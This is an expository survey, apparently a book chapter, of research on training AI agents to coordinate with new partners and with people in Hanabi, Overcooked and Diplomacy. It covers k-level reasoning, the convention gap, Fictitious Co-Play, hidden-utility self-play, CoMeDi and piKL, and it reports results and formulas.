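K-level reasoning comes from research on how people think in games. It starts with a random player at level 0, and each later level learns the best response to a partner who plays at the level below throughout the game. In a related method, cognitive hierarchies, each level learns to play with a mixture of all the lower levels.

While developing Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning and cognitive hierarchies in Hanabi, but neither method worked. The k-level agents averaged 6.87 points in cross-play at level 9 and 2.05 at level 10. The cognitive-hierarchy agents never passed 2.5 points in five levels, which took several days to train.

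In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) made k-level reasoning work mainly by training five levels at the same time, instead of the usual procedure of finishing each level before starting the next. Each level therefore practised with a partner that was still learning. Training took 24 hours in total, compared with 24 hours per level for the usual procedure.

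| Level-5 agent | One level at a time | All levels together |
|---|---|---|
| With the level 4 it trained with | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| With level 4 from other runs | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Cross-play with other level-5 agents | 17.17 | 22.14 |
| With human clone | 13.03 | 15.86 |

An agent can learn to read meaning into the quirks of a partner that no longer changes. Its own play then reflects those quirks, and the next level learns from that play. If all levels train together, the partner starts almost random and passes through many policies before its final one. Over the course of training, its moves reveal less about the hidden cards, so the agent has to rely more on literal information. To check this, Cui and colleagues trained networks to predict hidden cards from the moves of level-1 agents. Predictions were less accurate for a set of agents saved at different points in training than for the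 final agent alone.

A changing partner also exposes the agent to more positions. Agents trained one level at a time lost all their lives in about 20% of games with level-4 agents from other runs, compared with 0.4% of games with those from their own run. The 20% figure varied greatly between runs. For over 90% of the plays that ended a game this way, the agent's network gave the play a positive value and the safe alternatives negative ones. Because these values make no sense for a play that loses the game, Cui and colleagues conclude that the agent was in positions its training had not covered. As in Overcooked, the gain therefore comes from both fewer arbitrary codes and wider experience, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

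Cui and colleagues also trained an agent alongside the hierarchy to play with all its levels, mostly the top two. It averaged 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with a clone of human players. They report the second score as a record, compared with 16.00 for level 4 of off-belief learning, but the off-belief paper gives 16.76, so the two methods do about equally well with the clone. Three different procedures now produce agents that play well with agents from other runs of the same procedure, but the best scores with a human clone remain near 17.

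### The convention gap

A low score with a new partner doesn't identify which convention was missing. Fukushima and colleagues measure conventions more directly, by how often players succeed with cards that would be risky to play on literal information alone. For each card played, the researchers calculate the probability that it fails, given what the hints have stated and which cards are visible. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

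In one example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so the card can be played only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. Excluding the cards in view, it could be any of eight cards, three of which can be played (one red 2 and two blue 4s). The play therefore has a 5/8, or 62.5%, chance of failing. If a player makes eight such plays and only one fails, the actual failure rate is 12.5%, and the gap between the two rates is 50 percentage points.

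Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what has happened in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond the literal content of the hints. A positive gap is therefore evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information. That information need not come from an agreed convention, because a partner who hints at playable cards also produces a positive gap. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit will always have a gap of zero, even if the hints were informative.

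They applied the measure to 1,000 games at each level of off-belief learning, including a fifth level that Hu and colleagues had released but not reported on. For comparison, they used 425 games between people on the Hanabi site hanab.live.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
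| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Level 1 plays cards that look almost risk-free on literal information, close to the zero risk expected of literal players. Each later level plays cards that look riskier by this measure but fails less often than level 1. People play the cards that look riskiest, and they fail about twice as often as level 5.

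The people made more use of what their partners' choices implied than level 5 did, but this gap does not measure skill. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that the human games averaged 18.52 points, while level 5 averaged 24.16 when paired with a copy of itself.

### What people do that the agents don't

Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays by situation to find out which conventions people and agents share. About three quarters of level 5's gap comes from one habit, playing a card as soon as the partner has pointed out its colour. On literal information alone, these plays would fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% do, a gap of 40.3 points. People's gap on the same kind of play is almost identical, at 40.9 points. Off-belief learning thus produced, without data from human games, a convention that people use. A player can work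 it out by asking why a helpful partner would spend a hint on that card, as Ben did with Ann.

Level 5 depends heavily on this convention. When the researchers prevented it from playing such cards immediately, it lost 2.03 points per game and often played the same cards one turn later. When they also prevented it from playing the cards later unless it had also learned their rank, it lost 5.77 points.

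People and level 5 differ most clearly in their use of hints that point to one card but convey information about another, as in the finesse. Plays made right after a colour hint to another card were 2.64% of people's plays, with a gap of 61.3 points, and 0.28% of level 5's plays, with a gap of 13.7 points. After rank hints, the gap was 41.1 points for people and 10.3 for level 5. In 193 cases, people responded to a colour hint by playing a card that no hint had touched. Based on literal information, 69.6% of these plays would have failed, but only 5.7% did.

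These plays are rare, but they add about 2.2 points to the human gap and less than 0.1 to level 5's. That difference is a large part of the 4.5 points between the two gaps. People also did better than level 5 with cards that a partner had hinted at earlier, where the gap was 16.8 points for people and 6.4 for level 5.

More levels of the same training may not produce the finesse. People were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, even outside the situations where people's gap exceeds that of every level. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the base policy is the obstacle. Each level interprets a hint based on when the level below would have given it. Level 1's hints state facts about the cards they touch, so level 2 learns to draw conclusions about those cards. Unless some level starts hinting at one card to get another played, the next level has no such hints to learn from. They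 offer this as one interpretation and have not tested it.

The human games come from a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, including the finesse. The figures therefore apply to trained players, but casual players may have a smaller gap and seldom use the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal found the same pattern in a second collection of 1,858 games, with an overall gap of 27.62 points, but those games came from the same site and community. Neither an agent trained without human data nor a person who had never studied the system could reasonably be expected to reproduce all of it.

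An agent without conventions can mislead a partner that has them. When level 5 played with level 1, 13.3% of level 5's plays right after a colour hint failed, compared with about 1% when it played with copies of itself. Level 5 still treated the hint as a signal to play the card, although level 1 did not use colour hints that way. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than two copies of level 1 playing together.

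People make the same mistake. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 recorded games in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written programs. Two of the programs, Full and Intentional, chose hints by the action they were meant to prompt. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without aiming for a particular action. Judged by literal information alone, the risks people took should have failed 38% to 41% of the time with each program. They actually failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. This gap between Outer and the other two also appeared among people who had played with both kinds of program, so it is not explained by weaker players happening to meet Outer.

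## Does training with many different partners prepare an agent for people?

Other-Play and off-belief learning are designed to keep arbitrary conventions out of an agent's play. Another approach is to let each self-play run settle on its own convention, then train a new agent with the resulting agents as partners. The new agent can't score well with all of them by relying on a single convention, so it may learn to watch its partner and adapt. Nearly all of this research uses Overcooked, where players have time to adjust to each other during a game.

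### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version of this method Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. They saved each agent at regular intervals and kept three versions of it: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the version whose score was closest to half the finished agent's. This gave them a pool of 96 partners.

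They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners' policies no longer changed, and the new agent looked for the policy π with the highest average score across the pool:

max over π of (1/96) Σ J(π, πₖ),

where J(π, πₖ) is the average score of π with partner k.

Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions. For example, two cooks who meet head-on can pass each other on the left or on the right, and a large pool should contain agents with each habit. The saved versions add partners of different skill levels without extra training. Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent adapts. It has a memory, so it can use its partner's earlier moves to choose its own. When a whole population learns together, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, its members can drift towards the same way of playing.

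This method works only if the agent can see its partner's habits early enough in the game to adapt to them. In the one-move lever game, every fully trained partner would pull one of the nine full-value levers, and the best response would be to pull the lever most common in the pool. Two agents trained with different pools would match about one time in nine, no better than ordinary self-play agents. Over many rounds, an agent could see which lever its partner always pulled and then pull the same one.

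### Why the early versions matter

Strouse and colleagues trained agents with different pools of partners, then tested them with new partners to find out which kind of variety helped. The figures are soups delivered per game, averaged over the five kitchens.

| Practice pool | With human clone | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of each agent | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
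| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Three versions, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Leaving out the early versions more than halved the score with the human clone. Pool size mattered less. An agent trained with 12 partners from only four self-play runs still delivered 8.4 soups with the clone, well ahead of the agent trained with 32 finished partners. Using more than 32 runs did not clearly improve scores.

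Early versions are slow and clumsy, so training with them teaches the agent not to count on an efficient partner. They also stand idle, get in the way and leave things in odd places, which puts the agent in positions that two experts would never reach. In the later tests with people, the human players often stood still, which finished self-play agents seldom do. The comparison between pools can't show how much of the gain came from lower expectations of the partner and how much from wider experience.

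### Playing with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with the order of kitchens and agents randomised. After every second game, they rated which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned a fixed payment plus a bonus of 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 3.4 soups per game across all the agents.

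People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, or an agent trained with a clone of human players (p < .001 for each). It did at least as well as the other three in every kitchen. It again did much worse without the early versions in its pool.

The recorded moves suggest why. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more often than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, a sign that it and its partner blocked each other less. In kitchens with two pots, it used its more-used pot 55.5% of the time, and people divided their use almost as evenly. The other agents used one pot much more than the other, as Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent had. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others seemed stuck until the participant got out of the way.

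### Does this show that human data is unnecessary?

The win over the agent trained with a human clone is the strongest evidence here against the need for human data. But the winning agent had practised with 96 partners and the other with a single clone, so the comparison does not separate the effect of human data from the effect of variety. A fairer test would compare two pools of the same size, one built from human games and one from self-play. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining varied partners with human-like play might produce a stronger agent than either alone.

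The clone was also built from very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, a third less play than Carroll and colleagues had used, and split them between the clone used for practice and the clone used for testing. They report that their clones performed about as well as the earlier ones, but the earlier clones had played much worse than people in two of the five kitchens.

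People's stated preferences were less decisive than the scores. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, but the difference was only just significant (p = .047) and would not remain so after a correction for the four comparisons made. They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the jointly trained population (p = .003), although they delivered about the same number of soups with each. Practice with a human clone may therefore give an agent qualities that people notice but the score doesn't measure.

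Human data also played a small part in the design of the experiment, although the agent never trained on human games. The researchers chose a pool of 32 because scores with the human clone levelled off at that size. A somewhat smaller or larger pool would have made little difference, but someone without any human data would have needed another way to choose the size.

### Half-trained agents and human beginners

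Fictitious Co-Play uses half-trained agents to stand in for less skilled people. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this substitution in Overcooked and found that self-play agents learned the game in a different pattern from people, and that a partly trained agent behaved very differently from a person of low skill. This is because a person starts the game already knowing how kitchens work and that it is no use walking into someone, while a network has to learn both. Halfway through training, it may have learned the best route to the pot and still get stuck behind a partner.

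The 114-person study shows that practice partners can be useful without resembling people. But the agent still learns to play with whichever partners are in its training pool. A third of the partners in Fictitious Co-Play are untrained networks that act more or less at random, and the training objective gives each of them as much weight as a fully trained agent. If few people play like that, the agent may score lower with ordinary partners in order to score higher with partners it will rarely meet.

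*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes practice partners designed to have the same weaknesses as people. They play a game in which two players land a spacecraft together, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Information reaches the simulated partners about 80 to 110 milliseconds late. They take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then pause before they can act again. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. The researchers took these limits from published measurements of human reaction and perception, and gave each partner its own values within the human range. Training used no recordings of people playing the game.

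A pilot compared 20 people, who played the game alone, with the simulated players on 22 features of their play. The overall difference between people and the partners with human-like limits was 4.12, compared with 7.41 between people and unrestricted agents. Two random halves of the human group typically differed by 1.19. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the limited partners 1.62 times and the unrestricted agents 6.12 times. However, slow reactions did not explain some of people's habits. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the limited partners took 131, and the unrestricted agents were closer than the limited partners to people in how often they left the controls alone.

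Training with more human-like partners has not yet produced a better teammate. Simmons and colleagues tested two agents with simulated partners that neither had trained with. The agent trained with limited partners scored about the same as the one trained by Fictitious Co-Play (a difference of 4 points on scores of around 250, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 10). A study in which 100 people will play with each type of agent has been designed but not yet run.

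### When people want tomato soup

All the partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned from the same reward, so even the less skilled ones were learning to be efficient. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a pool can miss a strategy entirely. In the paper's Distant Tomato kitchen, players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in the pool learned to make only onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them.

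A person may prefer to make tomato soup even though onion soup scores higher. When someone put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions anyway, producing a mixed soup worth nothing. It had trained with partners that made onion soup in many different ways, but never with one that wanted to make another soup. Adding more partners would not have helped, because they would also have learned that onions score higher.

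Yu and colleagues' solution, hidden-utility self-play, gives each practice partner a private reward. One player tries to maximise the game's score, while the other maximises

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ.

Each φ records whether a certain event has just happened, such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup. The weights w, drawn at random, set how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. A partner with a large weight on putting tomatoes in pots learns to cook with tomatoes. The researchers train a pair of agents for each set of weights, keep the partner with the private reward, and remove partners whose games involve similar events. Half of the final pool of 36 comes from this procedure and half from agents that pursue the ordinary score. The new agent then trains with the whole pool and is rewarded only with the ordinary score.

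Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This does not guarantee that the method can represent every human habit, because a private reward that is always zero makes every policy equally good and so satisfies the theorem without producing any particular habit. In practice, the pool contains only partners whose preferences can be expressed using a list of game events, and someone who knows the game has to write that list.

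The gain was very large when the list covered the partner's preference. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the agent scored 278 points, while a Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 16 and the best of the other methods scored 23. The training pool did not include this scripted partner, but the private rewards covered events like putting a tomato in a pot.

Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, in five groups with one kitchen per group. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, putting the new agent first. They then tried to score as high as possible. With the new agent, they did about as well as with the others in two of the three onion-only kitchens and better in the third, Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several recipes and three pots, the new agent averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the other agents, which tended to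 ignore the middle pot.

In Distant Tomato, only the new agent ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot a person had started, doing so 1.4 times per game. Learning to help tomato cooks did not make it worse with people who preferred onions. It averaged 340 points with them, compared with 344 for Fictitious Co-Play, and a difference that small means little with about a dozen people per kitchen.

Instructions also affected the result. People told to aim for a high score may give up their own preferences and adapt to the agent, so the score alone can hide the problem that the private rewards were meant to solve. Yu and colleagues therefore use people's opinions, rather than the score, as their main measure.

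### Looking for different conventions

Random seeds and random weights don't guarantee a varied pool, since many runs may end with nearly the same policy. A common remedy rewards agents for choosing different actions from one another, but those differences may not affect a partner, as when two cooks take different paths to the same pot. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead count two conventions as different only when an agent following one scores badly with an agent following the other. Their method, CoMeDi, adds conventions to the pool one at a time, and each new one has to score well with a copy of itself and badly with those already in the pool.

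On its own, this objective rewards sabotage. Suppose an agent starts every game by putting a plate in a strange place, and only its own copy has learned to pick the plate up. The agent can use this "handshake" to recognize its copy and cooperate with it, then do nothing for the rest of the game with anyone else. It will score very low with other partners, even if it cooks exactly as they do once its partner picks up the plate. The pool gains a saboteur instead of a new way of working, and people are unlikely to play like that.

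CoMeDi prevents this with a method Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. Each game begins with a random number of steps in which the agent plays sometimes with its copy and sometimes with an existing partner. The agent then plays the rest of the game with its copy, and only this part counts. It may therefore find a plate untouched on the counter and still need to earn points. A failed handshake is no longer a sign that sabotage will be rewarded, and sabotage now lowers the agent's reward.

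The new policy πₙ maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − αJ(πₙ, π\*) + βJₘ(πₙ, π\*).

Here π\* is the existing convention that works best with πₙ. The first term is the self-play score, the second penalises doing well with π\*, and the third is the mixed-play score. The coefficients α and β weight the last two terms.

A small game shows the effect of β. Two players stand on a line of five spaces, must move every turn, and earn points for landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play (β = 0), a player stepped off the line in 16% of games with the earlier convention, purely to keep the joint score down. At β = 0.5 this never happened, and the agent earned the full 2.0 points with a copy of itself. At β = 1 the penalty on compatibility had too little influence, and the new agent played exactly like the old one in 24% of games.

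Sarkar and colleagues then trained an agent to handle a pool of eight Overcooked conventions and tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, people averaged 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with an agent whose pool was built without mixed-play, 2.24 with one whose pool was built by rewarding different actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The drop from 3.68 to 2.48 is good evidence that mixed-play matters with real people, not only in small test games.

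People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, so Sarkar and colleagues describe their agent as better than human level. The difference was only narrowly significant (p = .045) and was measured in a single kitchen. They did not include Fictitious Co-Play or an agent trained with a human clone in this comparison, so the study doesn't show whether searching for incompatible conventions works better than using many random seeds.

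They also checked which conventions people followed. Using 5,000 situations from games between people and the CoMeDi agent, they trained a classifier to match each situation to one of the eight conventions. It made a confident match in 2,349 cases. Half of these matched the first convention, the ordinary self-play policy, and 20 of the 25 people followed it more than any other. Three of the eight conventions were never the best match.

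If most people's play was closest to the self-play convention, they can't have done so badly with the self-play agent only because its convention was unfamiliar. No one followed a convention perfectly, and the self-play agent had not practised with a partner who departed from its own. Participants complained that the agent blocked their way or stood by the onions doing nothing. The other conventions in the pool may have helped mainly by teaching the agent trained with them what to do when a person does something unexpected. However, people were matched to conventions based on their games with the CoMeDi agent, and they may have adjusted their play to suit it.

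### Changing the kitchen or blocking part of it

An agent can also train in varied surroundings instead of with varied partners. Jha and colleagues trained an agent by plain self-play in many kitchens, and it worked well with people. This result challenges the idea that an agent needs many partners, but their method requires a program that can generate new versions of the task.

Kang and colleagues vary the task without rebuilding it. They choose a situation that has come up in training, such as a cook standing in a certain spot, and penalise partners for getting close to it:

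penalised reward = R − α Σ 1/(distance to the blocked situation + ε).

R is the ordinary reward, α sets the size of the penalty, the sum covers all the blocked situations, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that has to avoid the usual corner learns to go round the other way. The partner knows which situations are blocked, but the new agent doesn't. The new agent practises half the time with such partners and half with a copy of itself. Blocking the only source of plates would make a partner useless, so the program gradually stops blocking situations when doing so would lower the score too much.

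The penalty is a private reward much like those in hidden-utility self-play, except that nobody has to write a list of events. In their game with four agents and four goals, Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with new partners from self-play's 77 to 236, and blocked situations raised it to 957, out of about 990. The researchers also compared the methods in Overcooked, pairing agents from separate runs of the same method:

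| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Many kitchens | Blocked situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

In Kang and colleagues' study, training in many kitchens did no better overall than training with many partners, although it used 100 times as many steps. This seems to conflict with Jha and colleagues' results, but Jha and colleagues tested their agents with people. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method separately for each kitchen, which gives it an advantage.

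Differences between implementations can be as large as differences between methods. In Forced Coordination, the self-play agents in this comparison averaged 10 points with partners from other runs, while those trained by Gessler and colleagues averaged 138. Yu and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play scored 161 with a human clone in Coordination Ring, where the best published score had been 107. When a paper reports that its new method beats an older one, some of the lead may come from better training of the whole system.

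Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play one-minute games without knowing which agent they were playing with. The agent trained with blocked situations scored highest in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions with people per soup delivered, and people rated their cooperation with it as the smoothest. Like the 114-person study, this shows that practice partners don't have to be modelled on people to prepare an agent for them.

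### Getting a teammate to do something useful

An agent that copes with every partner may still be passive. It can learn to stay out of the way and do whatever its partner leaves undone, even when the two could score more by working closely together. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) also reward agents for influencing their teammates. Their program estimates how likely a teammate is to take a certain helpful action in the next few steps, both with and without taking into account what the agent has just done. If putting an onion on the counter raises that chance from 20% to 60%, for example, the agent earns a bonus based on the difference of 0.4.

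The researchers use this bonus to build a pool of teams that cooperate in different ways. A second network learns to recognise which of these teams a game in progress most resembles. While the final agent trains with partners from the pool, it earns extra reward whenever the game becomes more like those of the high-scoring teams. The researchers want the agent to steer a new partner towards a better way of working instead of just following along.

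Thirty people tested the agent. Ten played with it one-on-one, and the other 20 played in pairs with the agent as a third cook. Everyone also played with agents trained by two other methods. One rewards the partners in its pool for acting differently from one another. The other, from Liang, Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), learns a model of the partners in a pool and uses it to generate new ones.

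In two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size, the steering agent scored significantly higher than both alternatives. With one person, it averaged 251, against 217 and 174, in a kitchen where ingredients have to pass through a long chain of steps. With two people, it averaged 479, against 435 and 423, in Forced Coordination. It is hard to succeed alone in both tasks, which fits the idea behind the method, but ten people or pairs per condition is a small sample.

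The game also advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so people were under less time pressure than in the earlier studies. Participants in Sheng and Paleja's study trusted their machine teammates less than their human ones, despite the higher scores.

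## What does human data add, and how is it used?

Practice with varied partners teaches an agent to adapt, but gives it no information about which conventions people use. Records of human games contain that information, and researchers use them in three main ways. They train an agent to imitate people, train it to play well with a model that imitates people, or let it search for better moves while penalising it for straying from human play.

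### Imitating people

An agent that copies people shares their conventions, but it often plays worse than they do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess programs that other researchers trained to imitate players in narrow bands of skill. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than those players, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, programs trained to imitate top players have reached only a middling expert level on online servers. Strong players look several moves ahead, but a network that predicts their move in one step does not.

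Imitation can also remove mistakes. Models trained to imitate weaker chess players seem to play better than those players if they always choose the most likely move. Different people make different mistakes, so a particular mistake is seldom the most likely move.

In Hanabi, the way a cloned policy chooses its moves greatly affects its score. Jacob and colleagues cloned a policy from about 236,000 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena, in which people averaged 15.88 points. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.72 when they always made their most likely move, but 8.81 when they chose moves at random in the proportions the clone predicted for people. A team that loses three lives scores zero, so even rare blunders greatly lower the average score.

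### Learning to play with the clone

An agent can instead learn the best response to a clone, as Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent did in Overcooked. A clone is reliable only in situations like those in the recorded games, though this would be the best possible method if the clone modeled people perfectly. During reinforcement learning, the agent tries many actions that no person would take, and the clone's reactions to them are more or less arbitrary. If a reaction happens to help, the agent learns to rely on it. For example, a Hanabi agent might learn that a strange hint makes the clone play the right card, even though it would only confuse a person.

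In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent as a best response to a clone of human Hanabi players, and they suspect it learned to exploit the clone's flaws. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.72 points. The agent and the clone averaged 23.19, which the researchers thought was too high with such a weak partner. The score alone doesn't prove exploitation, since a stronger player would also raise the team's score by playing well.

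BRBot, one of the four agents in the 200-game Diplomacy tournament, was a best response of this kind. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it to play one power while a human clone played the other six. It averaged 23%, well above DORA's 13%, but the experts who reviewed its games criticised how it cooperated. One found that it kept signalling that it wanted to work with everybody, which made the signals uninformative. Another saw it support other players' moves into its own supply centres. It may have learned these habits because the clone responded to them better than people did, though nobody has tested this.

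### Searching for reward near human play

Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL, which rewards an agent for scoring well but charges it for playing unlike people. The agent tries to maximise

u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ).

Here u(π) is the average payoff of its policy π against the other players' current policies. The policy τ is cloned from human games, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one policy departs from another:

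KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The sum is over all available actions a. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and large if the agent often chooses actions that people rarely take.

For Diplomacy, piKL plays each turn many times in simulation, as DORA does, but with a different update. In round t, each player follows the policy

πₜ(a) ∝ exp[(Qₜ₋₁(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κₜ₋₁ + λ)].

Qₜ₋₁(a) is the average payoff that action a would have earned in the rounds so far, and κ is a number that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. (The sign ∝ means "in proportion to".) Once κ is negligible, the rule becomes

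π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

The agent therefore starts from how often people choose an action and adjusts that figure according to how good the action is.

Suppose move A is worth 1.0 and people play it 5% of the time, while move B is worth 0.8 and they play it the other 95%. The probability that the agent chooses A is then

1 / (1 + 19e^(−0.2/λ)),

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5% and 0.2 is A's advantage. At λ = 1 the agent chooses A about 6% of the time, nearly the same as people do. At λ = 0.1 it chooses A 28% of the time, and at λ = 0.01 almost always. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.07.

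At λ = 0.1, the penalty makes the agent mix the moves. Always playing A earns 1.0, but the penalty of 0.30 reduces this to 0.70. Copying people exactly earns 0.81 with no penalty. Playing A 28% of the time gives the highest total, about 0.83.

The penalty can also prevent the drift that occurred when self-play started from human play. In the invented game with three ways to cooperate, people used A and B, but copies of an agent moved on to C, which worked poorly with people. Suppose the clone gives C a probability of 0.1%. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, two copies that start from human play settle on B, the improvement that also works with people, and choose C only about 2% of the time. If λ is only 0.02, they still drift to C, so the method depends on choosing a suitable value.

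If τ gives every action the same probability, piKL's rule matches the one Albatross uses to describe an imperfect partner in Overcooked, with 1/λ as the measure of skill. Both rules then make serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. Human data adds information about which mistakes and conventions people favour.

### Stronger and still human-like

Jacob and colleagues measured how human-like their agents remained by how often an agent's preferred move matched the one a person had made. In chess and Go, they added Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method of looking ahead that also keeps a policy close to its starting point. Search raised the match rate from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest Maia chess program, compared with players at its own level, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for their Go program. With some settings, the programs using search also won more than 90% of games against the clone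 without it. Search made the programs stronger and slightly more human-like, probably because good players look ahead too.

In Diplomacy, a piKL agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the clone did. In games against six copies of the clone, it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone did. With λ = 0.001, the agent scored higher and predicted people better than an agent that searched without a penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and HumanDNVI-NPU, which had started from human play, predicted 37.8%.

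The same researchers also tried piKL in Hanabi, where λ has to be larger because scores run up to 25. They measured how well the search predicted human moves and how well two copies of it played together:

| Penalty λ | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.23 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 8.81 |

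At λ = 10, the search predicted people's moves at least as well as the clone did and scored 15.23 on average. The players in every case sampled their moves from their policies, which is why the clone scored so low.

A small penalty for straying from the clone gave a higher score than no penalty, even though no people were playing. Each copy planned its moves assuming its partner would play like the clone. This assumption became false without a penalty because both copies strayed, but a small penalty kept each predictable enough for the other's plans to work.

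### Diplodocus

Players differ in skill, so no single λ describes them all. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore extended piKL to DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), which draws λ at random from a range of values in each round of the simulation. Lower values represent players who stick less closely to common human moves and choose the best move more reliably.

During a game, the agent models every player, including itself, with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. It models itself with the full range because the other players don't know how strong it is and will treat it as a typical opponent. It needs to predict their typical play, including mistakes, but has no reason to make the same mistakes.

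Suppose A is only 0.02 better than B in the earlier example. If the four values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 are equally likely, the agent expects another player to choose A about 59% of the time. The agent itself plays at 0.0001, so it almost always chooses A. For the first turn, Bakhtin and colleagues used higher values to make the agent's openings more varied and more like human ones.

An agent that uses no penalty for itself and an enormous one for everyone else is BRBot, the best response to a clone. If there is no penalty for anyone, the method looks for an ordinary equilibrium, as DORA does. DiL-piKL falls between the two. It models people as following human conventions but making fewer serious mistakes than the clone.

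Bakhtin and colleagues used this method in place of DORA's equilibrium calculation during self-play, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. The cloned policy τ stayed fixed throughout training, so the copies could not drift away from human play together. The value network also learned to estimate how positions would turn out between competent, human-like players. The researchers think this helps in positions that can be held only with accurate defence, where a clone would often blunder and lose.

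They trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, the first with a stronger minimum penalty. They tested both in the human tournament and in a mixed group of programs:

| Agent | Score among people | Score among programs |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 18% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | not entered | 20% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The two versions ranked first and third in the tournament. But Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Each agent's average in the human games has a standard error of three or four points. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6 on the difference. Its 14-point lead over DORA is much less likely to be due to chance. The tournament is therefore good evidence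 for using human data, but it only weakly supports the claim that piKL is better than a simple best response to a clone.

Among the programs, Diplodocus was clearly ahead of BRBot, with standard errors of about one point. However, five of the eight programs in that group used DiL-piKL themselves. Diplodocus had been trained for opponents of this kind, which may have exaggerated its advantage.

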